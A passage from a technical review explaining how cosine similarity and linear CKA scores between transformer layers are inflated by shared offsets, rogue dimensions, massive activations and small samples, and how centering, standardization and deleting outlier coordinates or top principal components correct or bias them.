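# Corrections to cosine and CKA comparisons of language model layers: whitening, standardization and debiasing

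## How layers are compared, and what distorts the scores

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long vector of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer changes them. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. To study what individual layers contribute, researchers often compare hidden states from different depths, usually with cosine similarity or centered kernel alignment (CKA). Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, while CKA measures how similarly two layers arrange a whole set of tokens. Both scores are often close to their maximum of 1 for the late layers, roughly the last third of the stack.

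Layers that change almost nothing would produce a high similarity score, but so would a single enormous coordinate, an offset that all tokens share, a few unusual tokens, or a sample that is too small. Researchers have proposed corrections for each of these distortions, but most of the corrections introduce some bias of their own. Judging them requires knowing exactly how the uncorrected scores are calculated.

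### Why neighbouring layers start out similar

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name residual stream for the running sum of a token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer does not replace this sum. It computes an update and adds it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the step out for the standard modern design. The attention part of layer l, which moves information between tokens, computes an output aₗ from a normalized copy of the hidden state hₗ. The feed-forward part then computes mₗ from a normalized copy of hₗ + aₗ. The next hidden state is

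hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ

so hₗ is still there in full unless the update happens to cancel part of it.

Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, and this alone raises the cosine between neighbouring layers. If the update is r times as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the cosine between the stream before and after the update is 1/√(1 + r²). An update a fifth as long as the stream therefore gives a cosine of 0.98.

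The effect grows with depth. Csordás and colleagues point out that in an untrained model, normalization gives every sublayer's output the same expected length, while the residual stream keeps growing. Suppose the stream is the sum of l orthogonal vectors of equal length, and the next layer adds one more. The cosine between the stream before and after that layer is √(l/(l+1)), which rises from 0.71 for l = 1 to 0.98 for l = 30 even without training.

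Training could undo this by making the later layers' weights larger, but most training recipes include weight decay, which penalizes large weights. In Llama 3.1 70B, which Csordás and colleagues measured on ten grade-school maths problems, the length of the updates relative to the stream held steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and grew again only in the last few layers. The updates also changed direction at about the middle, from pointing against the stream in much of the first half to pointing along it in the second. An update that points along the stream makes the vector longer without turning it, which raises the cosine further. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports both trends in several model families, with the early Phi-1 model as the main exception on direction.

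So a high cosine between adjacent late layers is roughly what one should expect before learning anything about the particular model.

### Two cosines that are easy to confuse

The cosine of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). Papers on language models use it in two different ways.

Cross-layer cosine compares a token's hidden states at two layers. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to turn this into a score for a layer. The score is one minus the cosine between the layer's input and output for each token, averaged over the tokens of a text and then over texts. A layer that never changes the direction of its input scores 0.

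Between-token cosine compares the hidden states of two tokens at the same layer. Its average over random pairs of tokens is the standard measure of anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, estimated it from 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens. They found values between 0.10 and 0.13 for Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector. At layer 11 of XLNet, a 12-layer transformer, the value was 0.98, which means that random pairs of tokens pointed in almost the same direction on average.

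Cross-layer and between-token cosines can vary independently. A layer that adds nothing to its input has a cross-layer cosine of 1, however much the hidden states differ between tokens. If a layer instead rotated all hidden states together by 90 degrees, every cross-layer cosine would be 0 and every between-token cosine would stay the same. In practice the two often rise together, because a large component shared by all tokens and preserved from layer to layer raises both.

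In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) compare adjacent layers to find those that add little. They also compare the final tokens of different questions at the same layer. For questions in one language, this similarity falls in the middle layers and rises again towards the end, which they interpret as the model converting abstract content back into that language. But their formulas apply cosine to the raw hidden states, so a growing common offset in the late layers could also cause some of the rise, and the curves alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

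### Linear CKA, step by step

Cosine compares vectors coordinate by coordinate, so it requires both layers to use their coordinates in the same way. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed CKA, which doesn't have that requirement, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. CKA measures how closely the relations among tokens in one layer match those in the other. The linear version, which nearly everyone uses, works as follows.

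1. Run n tokens through the model. Stack their hidden states at one layer as the rows of a matrix X, and those at the other layer as the rows of Y. The rows must list the same tokens in the same order, but X and Y may differ in width.
2. Compute the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each is an n by n table of dot products, with one entry for every pair of tokens at that layer.
3. Center both tables: K′ = HKH and L′ = HLH, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ. This gives the same result as subtracting the average hidden state from every row of X and Y before step 2.
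4. Multiply K′ and L′ entry by entry and add up the products. Divide by the square root of the sum of squared entries of K′, and by the same quantity for L′.

The CKA score lies between 0 and 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between the two centered tables. CKA is therefore also a cosine, taken between two lists of n² relations.

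Three changes to a layer's hidden states don't affect its CKA score. Rotating them all together changes no dot product. Multiplying them all by the same number introduces a factor that cancels in the division. Adding the same vector to all of them has no effect because centering removes it. The layer that rotated every hidden state by 90 degrees therefore has a CKA of exactly 1 with its input, although the cross-layer cosine is 0.

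Stretching some coordinates more than others changes CKA. Kornblith and colleagues intended this, arguing that the relative size of directions carries information because networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large directions. However, this means a direction with very large variance strongly affects the score, whether or not it matters to the model's computation.

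### Three distortions

**A nonzero mean** can raise the cosine between hidden states that are otherwise orthogonal. If two hidden states both have the value 50 in one coordinate, and their remaining parts are orthogonal with length 10 each, their dot product is 50² = 2500. Each has a squared length of 2500 + 100 = 2600, so their cosine is 2500/2600 = 0.96. Without the shared coordinate, it is 0. The same calculation applies to two tokens at one layer or one token at two layers.

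Real models have coordinates like this. Timkey and van Schijndel split the cosine into a sum of one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), to measure how much each coordinate contributes to the anisotropy. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates contributed at least 99% of it. In that model's final layer, the coordinate that contributes most has a mean of 180, while the others average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

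CKA is not affected by this distortion, as an example with four tokens shows. Tokens A, B, C and D all have the value 50 on one coordinate at both layers. At the earlier layer, A and B also have +10 on a second coordinate, while C and D have −10. At the later layer, A and C have +10 on a third coordinate, while B and D have −10. Every token's cross-layer cosine is 0.96, which suggests that the layers are nearly identical, even though the earlier layer groups A with B and the later one groups A with C. The CKA is 0 because centering removes the constant 50, and the two patterns that remain are uncorrelated across the tokens.

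A few directions of very large variance can dominate CKA even after centering. Suppose the big coordinate in the example is instead +50 for A and D and −50 for B and C at both layers. Its mean is 0, so centering doesn't change it. The cross-layer cosines are still 0.96, but CKA rises from 0 to 0.998 because the big coordinate now accounts for nearly all of each entry in both Gram matrices.

An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose mean or variance is far larger than the others'. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions and found that they tend to have both a large mean and a large variance. A large constant value raises all between-token cosines towards 1, but the remaining coordinates still determine which pairs of tokens are more alike than others. A large variance around zero need not raise the average cosine, but it makes that one coordinate determine which pairs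 look alike. This variance problem is severe in the final layer of XLNet, where cosines computed after deleting one coordinate accounted for under 3% of the variation in the original cosines.

A massive activation is one extreme value at one coordinate of one token, so it is narrower than an outlier dimension. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median of the hidden states at that layer. In LLaMA2-7B they found at most four among some 40,000 values, the largest being 2,622 against a median of 0.2. All of them were in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared at layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30. Sun and colleagues also identified outlier dimensions in the same model, using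 an older definition that requires large values at many tokens. None of these matched the two coordinates with massive activations, so a correction for one problem may well miss the other. Some models don't have massive activations. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found them in a wide range of models but not in OLMo-2-7B.

Cross-layer cosine is close to useless for a token with a massive activation. If one coordinate stays at 2,622, the rest of the vector could change completely and the cosine would still be above 0.99, as long as that rest had a length under about 260. Even several thousand ordinary coordinates with a median magnitude of 0.2 have a combined length far below that. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) similarly reports that in Qwen3-4B, the affected token's hidden state keeps its length and direction through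 the middle layers once the massive activation has appeared.

Centering does not protect CKA from extreme values that occur in only one or two tokens. Subtracting the average leaves those tokens far from all the rest, so the direction from the other tokens to them becomes the direction of largest variance. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced whole blocks of seemingly identical layers in image networks to a small group of such dominant inputs (*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*).

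**Having too few samples for the number of dimensions inflates CKA.** A small sample of tokens also makes an average of cosines noisy, but doesn't bias it upwards. When hidden states have many more coordinates than there are tokens, even random ones lie at nearly right angles to each other and have nearly equal lengths, so every Gram matrix is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and any two of them look alike. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) showed this with 1,024 samples of pure noise, raising the CKA between unrelated matrices just by giving one of them more columns. They were concerned with brain recordings, but the same problem arises when comparing layers on a few hundred tokens, because hidden states often have thousands of coordinates.

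| Distortion | Cross-layer cosine | Between-token cosine | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero mean | Raised, if both layers have a similar mean | Raised | No effect |
| A few directions of very large variance | Raised, if those directions persist between layers | Decides which pairs look alike | Raised, if both layers share those directions |
| Too few samples | Noisier, no upward push | Noisier, no upward push | Raised |

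### What people conclude from high scores

These distortions matter because researchers act on the scores. Shao and colleagues classify layers as "idle" when their similarity to the adjacent layer exceeds 95%, and describe them as adding little or no new information. In one case, these are layers 23 to 28. Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make a similar inference from CKA in *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs*. They compared all pairs of layers in LLaMA2-7B, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA3-8B and found blocks of highly similar layers through the middle of each model. They took these as a sign of "high functional redundancy" and built a method that merges such layers into one. They did not merge the first two layers or the last layer because those had lower scores.

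Hinostroza and colleagues reject any inference from high cosine to low importance, based on what happens when layers are removed. But the high score may not describe the layers at all. A cosine of 0.96 between adjacent late layers could mean that the later one makes a small adjustment, or that it rewrites everything except one fixed coordinate.

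## Centering and standardizing each dimension

Subtracting the average hidden state is the simplest way to tell whether a layer makes a small change to the hidden state or a large one masked by a single constant coordinate. Standardization also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so high variance doesn't let a coordinate dominate either. Both operations take a few lines of code and need a sample of tokens to estimate the averages.

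### What the two operations change

Take n tokens at one layer, and let xᵢ be the value of coordinate i in a token's hidden state. Let μᵢ be the average of xᵢ over the n tokens and σᵢ its standard deviation. Then

centered value = xᵢ − μᵢ

standardized value = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

A coordinate that never varies has σᵢ = 0 and no standardized value, so it has to stay at 0 or drop out.

After centering, cosine measures the angle between two hidden states from the average token instead of from zero. In the four-token example where every token has the value 50 on one coordinate, centering turns that coordinate into 0, and the cross-layer cosines drop from 0.96 to 0. In the variant where the big coordinate is +50 for two tokens and −50 for the other two, centering has no effect, but standardization turns every ±50 and every ±10 into ±1. Each layer then has two equally strong patterns, one of which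 it shares with the other layer, so the cross-layer cosines and CKA are both 0.5.

The average centered cosine between random pairs of tokens is close to 0 almost by construction, because deviations from an average cancel out. Low anisotropy after centering is therefore weak evidence that the correction worked. A more useful check is which coordinates most affect which pairs look similar. If a coordinate has mean m and standard deviation s, the product of its values at two independent tokens has variance 2m²s² + s⁴. Centering removes the 2m²s² part, which is over 99% of the total when m is ten times s. The s⁴ part remains, and it grows steeply with s. Suppose one of 768 uncorrelated coordinates has a standard deviation ten times that of each of the others. That coordinate holds 12% of the total variance but accounts for 93% of the variance in centered dot products. After standardization,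 it accounts for 1/768.

CKA already includes centering, so only the division by σᵢ changes it. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA can be written in terms of coordinates instead of tokens:

CKA = Σ cov(xᵢ, yⱼ)² / √( Σ cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)² · Σ cov(yᵢ, yⱼ)² )

Each sum runs over all pairs of coordinates, with x from one layer and y from the other. Standardizing both layers replaces every covariance in this formula with a correlation. The unstandardized formula squares each coordinate's variance, which gives the same fourth power of s as before.

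Centering each dimension is different from subtracting the average of a vector's own coordinates from that vector, which turns cosine into Pearson correlation. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared cosine and Pearson correlation on nineteen text encoders and seven datasets. Their agreement with human labels never differed by more than 0.0002 in rank correlation. In XLNet, for example, one coordinate has a mean of 180, but the average over all 768 coordinates of such a vector is only about 0.15, so subtracting that average barely changes the vector.

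### Rogue dimensions in four models

Most of the evidence for standardization comes from Timkey and van Schijndel. They ran Wikipedia text through BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, each with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. For each layer, they computed each coordinate's share of the average cosine between tokens. They then deleted the coordinates with the largest shares, recomputed the cosines and squared the correlation between the old and new values. This r² is the share of the variation in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates account for.

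| Model, layer | Mean between-token cosine | Share of top coordinate | Share of top three | r² after deleting one | r² after deleting three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 11 | 0.640 | 28% | 81% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| BERT, 12 | 0.370 | 69% | 70% | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa, 11 | 0.696 | 67% | 95% | 0.591 | 0.319 |
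| RoBERTa, 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 98% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

Timkey and van Schijndel also list results for five deletions, but these match the results for three deletions to the third decimal in every layer of all four transformers. The two columns differ for Word2Vec and GloVe. This looks like a copying error, and it is unclear whether the transformer values are for three or five deletions.

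A coordinate can supply much of the average cosine yet have little effect on the r². In the last layer of GPT-2, one coordinate supplies 76% of the average cosine, but deleting it leaves most of the variation in place, so it behaves largely like a constant. In layer 11 of BERT, deleting a single coordinate leaves cosines almost unrelated to the original ones. Deleting five coordinates brought the average cosine to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model. It also reversed an earlier finding that two uses of the same word in the late layers of GPT-2 are hardly more alike than two random words. After the deletion, uses of the same word were clearly more alike than random words at every layer.

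A single coordinate can dominate the cosine between two tokens. In the last layer of XLNet, the coordinate with a mean of 180 contributes about 180² = 32,400 to their dot product. The other 767 coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.77 and together add about 767 × 0.77² = 455 to each token's squared length. If the tokens are unrelated in those coordinates, their cosine is 32,400 / 32,855 = 0.986. The measured average for that layer is lower, at 0.884, presumably because the large coordinate varies between tokens. For example, a token with a value of 20 there would have a cosine of only 0.68 with a token at 180. The coordinate's large variance is also why centering fails in this layer.

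### Whether the large coordinates matter to predictions

If a model's predictions depended mainly on its rogue dimensions, a cosine dominated by those dimensions would be a fair measure of similarity. To test whether they do, Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 for identical distributions) averaged over 10,000 predictions.

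In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine, called rogue dimensions, had almost no effect on predictions. The mismatch between their influence on cosine and on predictions was smaller in BERT. Rogue dimensions often affected predictions more than ordinary coordinates did, but much less than their share of the cosine would suggest. Their values were often extreme at full stops or at the first position of the input.

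Rogue dimensions aren't necessarily noise, because one may carry little information about a token and still control how strongly every other coordinate counts. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) points out that each block divides its input by a scale computed over all coordinates. A rogue dimension dominates that scale, so a small relative error in its value disturbs every other coordinate at the next step. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed coordinates through the normalization's own weights, which act after this division, so their test excludes this effect.

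### Four remedies against human ratings

Timkey and van Schijndel then asked whether corrected cosines are more informative. They took 4,577 word pairs from four datasets in which people had rated how similar or related two words are. For each word they averaged the hidden states from 200 to 500 sentences, and they checked how well the cosines reproduced the order of the human ratings. They compared the raw cosine with four remedies:

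- **Mean subtraction** helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still decided which pairs looked alike.
- **Standardization** gave the most consistent gains. It improved every layer except the early layers of BERT.
- **Top-component removal**, which here meant subtracting the mean and deleting the seven directions of largest variance, generally worked, but left the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 about as poor as before. Deleting only one direction worked better in RoBERTa. No number of deletions rescued the final layer of GPT-2.
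- **Ranking**, which replaces each coordinate's value with its rank within the vector, helped in all layers of all models, though often by less than standardization or top-component removal.

Plain mean subtraction works well in BERT even though one coordinate drives nearly all the variation in its raw cosines at layer 11. The 2m²s² term may explain why. A coordinate whose mean is far from zero produces a lot of variation even if its own spread is modest, and subtracting the mean removes that part of the variation.

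The most important result is that the late layers' apparent loss of information about word meaning came from using raw cosines. After standardization, these layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better.

Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, tested standardization on the same four models with seven word-similarity datasets and three sets of word analogies. They computed separate means and standard deviations for each layer, and they too saw the largest gains in the higher layers. The exceptions were the lower layers of BERT and the last two layers of RoBERTa. The RoBERTa result conflicts with Timkey and van Schijndel's, so the benefit in late layers isn't universal. Combining standardization with top-component removal gave the best results on the word tasks, which suggests that each corrects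 something the other doesn't.

Sajjad and colleagues also tried rescaling each coordinate to run from 0 to 1, but this did worse than no correction. This is probably because the rescaling equalizes the spread of the coordinates but leaves their means above zero, which gives all tokens a common offset again.

### From pairs of tokens to pairs of layers

All of these results are about two tokens at one layer. Hinostroza and colleagues likewise describe Timkey and van Schijndel's work as raising a concern about comparing token embeddings rather than judging layers.

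A coordinate that is large at both layers dominates the cross-layer cosine too, by the same algebra. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the extreme values often remain in the same coordinate from layer to layer, which they attribute to the residual connections. This is good reason to expect inflated cross-layer cosines in these models.

The percentages and the ranking of the remedies do not carry over to comparisons between layers. Timkey and van Schijndel did not measure cross-layer cosine, and a test against human word ratings can't show which correction best reflects how much a layer changes its input. The baseline also differs. Centering brings the average cosine of random token pairs to about 0, but neighbouring layers can stay very similar because each layer only adds an update to the residual stream. If a score stays high after centering, a common offset can't explain it, but a few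 directions of large variance or small updates may.

### Newer models and longer texts

Standardization matters more when a model's variance is spread unevenly across coordinates. GPT-2 is an extreme case. Parupudi found that one coordinate held 41% of the variance of its sentence vectors, and that the mean cosine between random sentences was 0.996. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports more moderate values for a set of language models. After centering, the largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average (range 1% to 17%), and the top five held about 19%.

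In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a single coordinate with 9% of the variance could account for up to 98% of the variation in centered dot products. That figure assumes that the other coordinates are uncorrelated and share the remaining variance equally. Real coordinates are correlated, which lowers the figure.

In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, He, Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested how much standardizing LLaMA 2's hidden states changes the ranking of pairs by cosine similarity. They replaced compounds such as "eager beaver" with a synonym and computed the cosine between the original and altered versions, both for whole sentences and for the compounds alone. The rank correlation between scores before and after standardization was 0.96 for ordinary English sentences and 0.65 for English sentences with neutral, uninformative contexts.

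The ordinary sentences show that cosine scores can be high overall and still rank pairs meaningfully. Their average raw cosine was 0.992 with a synonym and 0.980 with a random replacement, yet standardization left the order of the synonym pairs almost unchanged, as one would expect if an offset raises all the scores together. Standardization changed the order of the neutral sentences much more, but He and colleagues did not test whether the new order was better. It is also unclear exactly what they standardized, because their main text mentions only the top three rogue dimensions, while their appendix describes the operation for every dimension.

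An uncorrected mean causes another problem when researchers average a text's hidden states into a single vector before taking the cosine. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show that this cosine grows with the length of the texts even if their content is random. They model each hidden state as a shared mean μ plus independent noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. Averaging keeps μ and shrinks the noise, so for texts of m and n tokens the expected cosine is approximately

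cos ≈ 1 / √( (1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n) ), with ρ = σ²d / ‖μ‖²

In their simulation, μ has length 10, σ is 1 and d is 4,096, so ρ ≈ 41. The formula then gives a cosine of 0.02 between two single tokens, 0.71 between two averages over 100 tokens each, and 0.79 if one of those averages covers 333 tokens instead.

Mitra and Kumar found the same effect in real models. For 164 programming problems solved in four languages, they measured how much closer the other languages' solutions were to the Python solution than to each other. In four code models, the ratio of text lengths alone explained 52% to 75% of the variation in this score. In Mistral-7B, length explained 23% of the variation in cosine between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German translations.

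Under this model, subtracting μ first removes the effect, because the expected cosine is then about 0 at any length. Mitra and Kumar instead recommend CKA on matched tokens, which sharply reduced the influence of length in their tests. But the CKA formula they print has no centering step. If their code follows the formula, the shared mean still contributes to the score, and the CKA of 0.9997 they report between English and French in Mistral-7B may largely reflect it. They also required only three shared tokens per pair of texts, which is very few for CKA.

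As a text gets longer, the cosine between its averaged hidden states at two layers approaches the cosine between the two layers' overall means. Computing the cosine for each token and then averaging the results avoids this.

### Biases that the corrections add

A low cosine after standardization can be as misleading as a high one before it, because standardization gives every coordinate equal weight, including those that hardly vary. Suppose half the coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and don't change between two layers, while the other half contain only noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 that is independent between layers. The centered cross-layer cosine is 0.998, which describes the layers reasonably well, but the standardized cosine is 0.5.

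Standardization also makes the result depend on the coordinate system. Take a layer with two uncorrelated coordinates, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other of 1, and compare it with a copy of itself rotated by 45 degrees. Ordinary CKA is exactly 1. With standardization it is 0.71, because the original coordinates are rescaled to equal variance, while the rotated coordinates already have equal variance and the copy keeps its dominant direction. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score unchanged by both rotations and the rescaling of single coordinates must be unchanged by every invertible linear map, as it is after whitening. The dependence on coordinates is tolerable within one model, since all layers write to the same residual stream and share its coordinates, but it is a serious problem when comparing two models.

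The rotated copy also shows that standardization corrects for a high-variance direction only if it lies along a coordinate, not if it is spread over many. For example, if every pair of 768 standardized coordinates has a correlation of 0.1, no individual coordinate looks unusual, but a single direction holds 10% of the variance and accounts for about nine tenths of the sum of squared correlations in the denominator of CKA.

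Both corrections depend on the token sample, especially on whether it includes the first token. The LLaMA2-7B coordinate that reaches 2,622 at one token and is close to 0 elsewhere has a mean of about 20 over a single passage of 128 tokens. Centering therefore subtracts 20 from this coordinate at every other token, which gives those tokens the kind of shared offset that centering is supposed to remove. If the rest of each vector has a length of about 20 (roughly the length given by 4,000 coordinates with a typical value of 0.3), the cosine between two otherwise unrelated tokens rises from 0 to about 0.5.

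A larger sample shrinks the false offset but doesn't solve the problem for standardization. With 1,024 tokens, the extreme token ends up 32 standard deviations from the mean in that coordinate, and all the others lie almost exactly at −0.03, so the coordinate barely distinguishes them. If the extreme token were left out, the same coordinate would count as much as any other. Anyone who reports a standardized score should say which tokens were used to compute the means and standard deviations.

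Standardizing each layer with its own means and standard deviations can hide changes that a layer makes. If a layer adds the same vector to every token, centering its input and output separately removes the change completely. If it triples half of the coordinates and leaves the rest alone, the centered cosine between input and output is about 0.89 when the two halves start out equally long. After separate standardization, the cosine is exactly 1, even though the next layer receives the two halves in very different proportions. Using one set of means and standard deviations for both layers preserves these changes, but then each layer's own mean is no longer zero, and part of the original offset problem returns.

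## Removing outlier dimensions, special tokens and top principal components

Standardization rescales the coordinates but keeps every coordinate and token. A blunter correction is to delete the coordinates, tokens or principal components that dominate the score, then recompute it. The choice of what to delete matters because each kind of deletion leaves some distortions that another would remove.

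### Columns, rows and directions

In the matrix X used to compute CKA, each row is a token and each column is a coordinate. Coordinate masking ranks the columns by size, for example by their average absolute value over many texts, and deletes the largest few. Token exclusion deletes rows, usually the first token of each text, and must delete the same rows for both layers.

Top-component removal deletes directions that need not line up with any coordinate. The first principal component is the direction along which the hidden states vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. If w₁ to w_D are unit vectors along the first D components, a centered hidden state x becomes

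x − (x·w₁)w₁ − … − (x·w_D)w_D

Mu and Viswanath (2018) proposed removing the top principal components from word vectors, under the name "all-but-the-top". Their rule of thumb is to remove about d/100 components from vectors with d coordinates. That means three components for a word vector with 300 coordinates, but 41 for a hidden state with 4,096.

A massive activation occupies one coordinate of one token, so masking the dimension, excluding the token or removing the top principal components can remove it. Excluding tokens does not remove an outlier dimension that is large for most tokens. If a dominant direction is spread over hundreds of coordinates, only removing principal components works.

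The first token is an easy candidate to exclude. Many models put the same start marker before every text. In a standard language model, a token receives information only from the tokens before it, so the marker's hidden state is the same for every text and carries no information about what follows. But excluding it may not be enough, since LLaMA2-7B also has massive activations at the first full stop or line break.

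### Why one direction can decide CKA

CKA has a form that shows how much each principal component contributes. For one layer, let uᵢ be a list of n numbers that records where each token falls along the i-th component, scaled to length 1. Let λᵢ be the variance along that component (the number of tokens only adds a constant factor, which cancels later). The centered Gram matrix is then a weighted sum:

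K′ = Σ λᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ

Write L′ = Σ μⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ for the other layer. Multiplying the tables uᵢuᵢᵀ and vⱼvⱼᵀ entry by entry and adding up the products gives (uᵢ·vⱼ)². Linear CKA is therefore

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / ( √Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ² )

If λ₁ and μ₁ are much larger than all the other variances, only the term with i = j = 1 matters in the numerator, and the denominator approaches λ₁μ₁. These factors cancel, which leaves

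CKA ≈ (u₁·v₁)²

This is the squared cosine between the two layers' first principal components, taken across tokens. Nothing else about the layers affects the score.

The first component can dominate CKA without holding most of the variance, because the variances enter the denominator squared. Suppose this component is identical at both layers and holds a share p of the variance, while the rest is spread evenly over 100 components that are unrelated between the layers. CKA is then p² / (p² + (1 − p)²/100), which gives 0.55 when p is 10%, 0.86 when it is 20% and 0.99 when it is 50%. CKA can therefore be 0.99 even when half the variance is unrelated between the layers. Removing the first component from both layers lowers CKA to 0.

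A low effective dimension is a warning sign of this. In the example with p = 50%, it is about 4, although each layer has 101 components. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* reports that the effective dimension dips in the middle layers of all eight models it covers, which range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. CKA scores for middle layers are therefore especially likely to depend on a few directions.

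### The block structure in image networks

The first clear demonstration came from image classifiers. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets (image networks with residual connections) of many depths and widths and computed CKA between all pairs of layers in each network. In the deep and wide ones, a long run of layers, mostly in the later part of the network, had nearly identical representations, a pattern they named the block structure. It also appeared in networks without residual connections, so additive updates can't fully explain it. Small samples can't fully explain it either, because the CKA estimator corrects for sample size.

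Inside the block, the first principal component accounted for a large share of the variance, and a map of the squared cosines between the layers' first components looked much like the map of CKA scores. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the first component from every layer, the block almost disappeared. In networks without a block, the first component accounted for relatively little variance, and the cosines looked little like the CKA scores.

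Their other experiments suggest that the block reflected a real property of the network, and that the score after deletion should not be taken as the true one. They trained a linear probe on each layer, a simple classifier that predicts the image's class from that layer's output. Probe accuracy hardly improved inside the block, whereas in networks without a block it rose steadily with depth. They also removed groups of layers one at a time, and in networks with a block, removing groups from the middle stage reduced accuracy only slightly. The uncorrected CKA had therefore identified layers that added little to the task, which the corrected score would not have shown.

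Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found that most test images had small values along the dominant component, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These were the same images throughout the block. In one training run they had blue backgrounds, and in another run of the same architecture they had white ones. Leaving out the 10% of images with the largest values eliminated the block in all three runs the study examined, and leaving out 1% was enough in one of them.

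When a dominant direction comes from a few inputs, deleting those inputs works as well as deleting the direction. Changing the type of CKA did not help. The blocks were strongest with linear CKA, but the other versions tested, including one based on cosine similarity between images, were also sensitive to the dominant images.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty that applied whenever the first principal component accounted for more than 20% of a layer's variance. This removed the block without reducing accuracy. The networks can evidently classify images well without such a component, which is some reason to treat it as a nuisance when comparing layers, though a network that has one may still use it. Nguyen and colleagues caution that changing how a network is trained can affect accuracy in other ways, and that large language models need a separate study.

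### A few components in LLaMA 2

In language models, more than one component seems to be responsible. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) measured the average CKA between each layer of LLaMA2-7B-Chat and its neighbours, using the hidden state of each input's last token. They saw a clear shift between layers 8 and 14 and very little change after layer 15, the usual pattern of nearly identical late layers.

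Liu and colleagues then compared the leading components of neighbouring layers using canonical correlation, which measures how well two sets of directions capture the same patterns across inputs, regardless of how much variance each direction has. The first component stayed almost the same throughout the model. The canonical correlation of the top three components rose and fell with CKA, while that of the top ten did not. For the 7B model, the rank correlation between the top-three curve and the CKA curve was between 0.86 and 0.95 on four datasets. On the fifth, Alpaca, it was only 0.41, but using the top four components raised it to 0.79. For the 13B model, the top-three rank correlation was at least 0.88 on all five datasets.

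Liu and colleagues found that the largest variances were nearly equal, so CKA can fall well below 1 even when the first component is stable across layers. For example, if three components of equal variance dominate two layers and the layers share only the first, the formula gives a CKA of 1/3.

This evidence comes from matching curves, not from deleting the components and recomputing CKA. The number three also seems to come from the fit, since Alpaca needed four. But the sample contains only last tokens, so massive activations at the first token can't explain why so few components matter.

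### Masking 1% of the coordinates in Qwen3

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *LastOPD*, compared layers across two models instead of within one. They studied distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. Before distillation began, the middle layers of their student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and their teacher, Qwen3-4B, had CKA scores of about 0.98 to 0.99, yet the student solved 24% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark and the teacher 83%. The scores also barely distinguished one pair of middle layers from another. Teacher layer 6 was the best match for every student layer from 1 to 15.

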